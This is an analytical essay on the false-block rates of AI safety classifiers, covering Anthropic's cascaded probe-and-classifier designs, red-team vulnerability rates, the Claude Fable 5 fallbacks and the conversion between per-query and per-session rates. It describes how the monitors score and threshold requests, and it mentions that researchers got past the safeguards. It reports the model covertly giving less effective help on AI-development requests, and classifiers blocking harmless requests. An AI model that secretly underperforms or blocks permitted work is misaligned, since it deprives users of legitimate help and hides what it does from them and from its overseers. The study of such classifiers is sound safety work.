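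Larger classifiers generally blocked fewer of the exam questions at the same detection rate. Sharma and colleagues infer that the classifiers didn't understand advanced chemistry well enough, and that better models will reduce the problem. That seems plausible for exam questions, but it is less clear for questions whose answers would help a chemist and a weapon maker equally, because understanding such a question perfectly would not reveal who was asking.

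### How Anthropic set the 2026 thresholds

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four systems for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first was a new implementation of the 2025 design, with separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply. The second replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. The researchers set the thresholds of these two systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat.

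The 0.1% target on WildChat needs no labels. It applies to the flag rate unless someone first removes the harmful conversations. If any of the flagged conversations were harmful, the false-block rate would be a little lower than 0.1%.

The third system was a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The smaller one scored every exchange and passed anything suspicious to the larger one, which decided whether to block. The researchers set the larger classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat when it ran alone. They set the smaller one's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. The smaller classifier's threshold did not directly limit how many benign exchanges it escalated.

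About 10% of traffic went to the larger classifier. The smaller classifier used about a third as much compute, so for every 100 exchanges the first stage used as much compute as 33 large-classifier checks, and the second stage used as much as 10. The first stage therefore accounted for 77% of the total. Raising the low threshold could have saved at most the other 23%, which is why the next step was to find a first stage that used less compute.

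The fourth system, intended for production, uses a linear probe as its first stage. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The final score combines the raw values behind the two scores:

final value = 0.55 × probe value + 0.45 × classifier value

The second check therefore no longer decides alone, as it did in the earlier cascade. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the final value is 1.2, so the system could block an exchange that the classifier alone would have allowed.

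The system scores each reply repeatedly while the model writes it, and stops the reply if any score exceeds the threshold. A long benign reply therefore has more chances to be blocked than a short one. To keep a single odd token from causing a false block, the researchers trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens and smooth its scores with a running average during use.

### Refusal rates on production traffic

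Anthropic ran the production system as a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of queries to the second stage. The complete system flagged, and would have refused, 0.05% of all queries, or about one in 110 of those escalated.

The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability here is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the testers' eight target questions.

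| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Production queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities per million red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The first two systems had a target of 0.1% on WildChat. Both refused a smaller share of production traffic, 0.073% and 0.038%, so two classifiers with the same flag rate on one collection of prompts can differ by a factor of almost two on another. For the cascade, the target applied only to the second stage running alone. The complete cascade refuses an exchange only if both stages flag it, so the first stage may explain part of the drop to 0.036%. Cunningham and colleagues don't state a WildChat target for the production system, so its 0.050% can't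 be compared with one.

In this case, false blocks fell when the thresholds moved from public WildChat prompts to production, whereas they rose in the experiments that moved thresholds from Dolly to ToxicChat. The results probably differ because WildChat, unlike Dolly, comes from real users. The researchers set a probe and two external classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the classifiers did.

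The production system's rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% refused by the new implementation of the old design. This comparison is fairer than the one Cunningham and colleagues make with the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests an improvement of almost 90%. The 2025 figure is an increase in refusals per conversation, while the 0.05% is a flag rate per query. If the average conversation in 2025 had contained five queries, 0.38% per conversation would have been about 0.08% per query. The systems also covered different topics, and the WildChat limits in 2025 were looser.

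The production system also refused more queries than the exchange classifier or the cascade, about 140 more per million than the cascade. Its main advantage is that it uses an eighth of the cascade's compute. The evidence that it is harder to attack is weaker. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate from 0.1 to 28 per million. That range includes the old design's rate of about 19 per million (13 in 695,000 attempts).

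It takes a lot of traffic to establish a small difference between flag rates. A company would need roughly seven million queries per system to distinguish a rate of 0.038% from 0.036% with 95% confidence, if the two samples were separate. Distinguishing 0.073% from 0.050% would take about 90,000 per system. Running both systems in shadow on the same queries would reduce these numbers, because only the queries on which they disagreed would affect the comparison.

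### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. It harms a benign user less than a refusal does, which is a reason to accept more fallbacks.

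The company announced that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, a figure it described as early data. It said it had tuned them cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

The session rate isn't a false-block rate, because it includes sessions in which someone did ask for help with a cyberattack and counts a session once whether the classifiers flagged one request or fifty. It also includes many benign requests that Anthropic chose to divert. To release the model quickly, the company had most biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 4.8, so a student's question about cell division could trigger a fallback without any classifier error.

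Anthropic has used two definitions of a false positive, and such a fallback counts as one under only the second. The system card for a later version, Fable 5.1, defines false positives as uses that the classifier is "not intended to block". By that definition, the student's question wasn't a false positive at launch. *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the same version, uses the term to mean flagging benign content, which makes the student's question a false positive. Labelling the same flagged requests under each definition would therefore give two different false-block rates.

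### Users' reports

Users soon reported fallbacks on requests unrelated to the restricted subjects. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a bug report by Mike Famulare, a research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling. He wrote that the classifier triggered on the first turn of essentially every session on his account in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In one session he had typed only "hello!". Other people filed similar reports.

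Famulare's report is good evidence that something went wrong, but it doesn't show how often this happens. People who get a normal reply to "hello!" don't file a report, so nobody knows how many similar sessions had no fallback. With an estimated 18 to 30 million users worldwide, according to the article, even a very rare fault would produce many complaints.

If each session had an independent 5% chance of a fallback, even five in a row would happen only about three times in ten million. Something particular to his account or setup therefore probably raised the scores, and "hello!" alone was probably not the cause. The average fallback rate per session can be low even when the model is nearly unusable for some people.

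User reports also depend on users knowing that a safeguard has intervened. At launch, Fable 5 could give less effective help, without telling the user, if it detected a request related to developing advanced language models. A benign user had no way to recognise a false positive, so an absence of complaints would not have been evidence that there were none. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company estimated such requests at 0.03% of traffic. After protests, Anthropic agreed to make the limits visible and warned that there would be more false positives in the meantime. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's admission to WIRED that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

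In its system card for Fable 5, Anthropic reports very low rates of needless refusal on test prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. These rates measure only the model's own responses, so they don't show how often the separate classifiers flag harmless coding or biology requests.

### Anthropic's later changes

The first change to the cybersecurity classifier increased false positives. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new classifier. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that this classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The announcement gives no figure for the increase.

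The company also said it deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably benign, and that it had made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin means blocking at a lower score, so attackers must also get further past the classifier before they reach dangerous material.

In August Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier by rewriting the constitution to exempt more benign uses, consulting experts, and retraining the classifier on new examples. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026), this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing. Questions about everyday health and basic biology became much less likely to trigger a fallback. Those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks, now to Claude Opus 5.

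In September, Fable 5.1 brought a similar change for cybersecurity. Anthropic describes it in one passage as 60% fewer false positives and in another as around 60% fewer interventions per session for Claude Code users. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also refers to interventions. False positives and interventions are different quantities, because an intervention can be correct. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them. If requests to find vulnerabilities had made up half of the earlier interventions, allowing them would have cut the total by 50% even if the classifier had not improved at distinguishing harmful requests from benign ones.

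The 85% figure for biology is similarly ambiguous. In August it referred to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September Anthropic wrote that the safeguards fired 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both could be true only if the two groups fell by the same proportion, or if nearly all the fallbacks had come from elementary questions.

Without a starting rate, neither percentage shows how many benign requests are still affected. An 85% reduction would take a rate of 2% down to 0.3%, and a rate of 0.2% down to 0.03%. A 60% fall in interventions per session also doesn't mean that 60% fewer sessions have one. For example, four sessions out of a hundred might have interventions, one with seven and the others with one each. Removing six from the first session cuts the total by 60%, from ten to four, but all four sessions still have an intervention. Anthropic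 says that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

Better figures would require someone with access to the flagged requests to label them. For Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days, partly to help it identify false positives. Under a newer arrangement, some customers will store the data themselves and, by default, do any human review. Anthropic would then need those customers to tell it how many of their blocked requests were benign.

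### Queries, sessions and users

Rates per query, per session and per user can differ a hundredfold for the same classifier. If each query has a probability q of being flagged, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flag in m queries is:

1 − (1 − q)^m

At a rate of 0.05%, or 500 refusals per million queries, about 9.5% of users who send 200 queries could get at least one refusal.

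The same formula converts a session rate into a query rate. If 5% of sessions have at least one fallback, the rate per request depends on how many requests a session contains:

| Requests per session | Fallback rate per request |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 20 | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.05% |

Fable 5's ceiling of 5% of sessions can't be ranked against the 0.05% of queries that the 2026 production classifiers flagged, because Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the average number of requests per session. The two rates would match at 100 requests per session, and Fable 5's ceiling would be a hundred times higher at one request per session. The classifiers also cover different subjects, and Fable 5's were meant to catch far more.

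Refusals aren't independent, because the same people keep asking about the same subjects. Suppose 1% of users work in a sensitive field and have 2.5% of their queries refused, while everyone else has about 0.025% refused. The overall rate is still 0.05%. If each user sends 200 queries, 5.9% of users get at least one refusal, compared with 9.5% if refusals were independent. But nearly everyone in the sensitive field gets at least one, and they average five each. A company has to count refusals by user as well as by query to detect this.

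Security work is one such field, and refusal rates there can be high. In a study by Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI systems, language models refused 12.2% of the time across 2,390 exchanges from a cyber-defence competition. The models themselves refused, without a separate classifier or threshold, so the figure isn't a false-block rate for any of the systems above. Because the exchanges came from a competition, there is better reason than in ordinary traffic to presume that the people asking were defenders. At a 12.2% refusal rate, and if refusals were independent, a defender who made 20 requests would have a 93% chance of at least one refusal.
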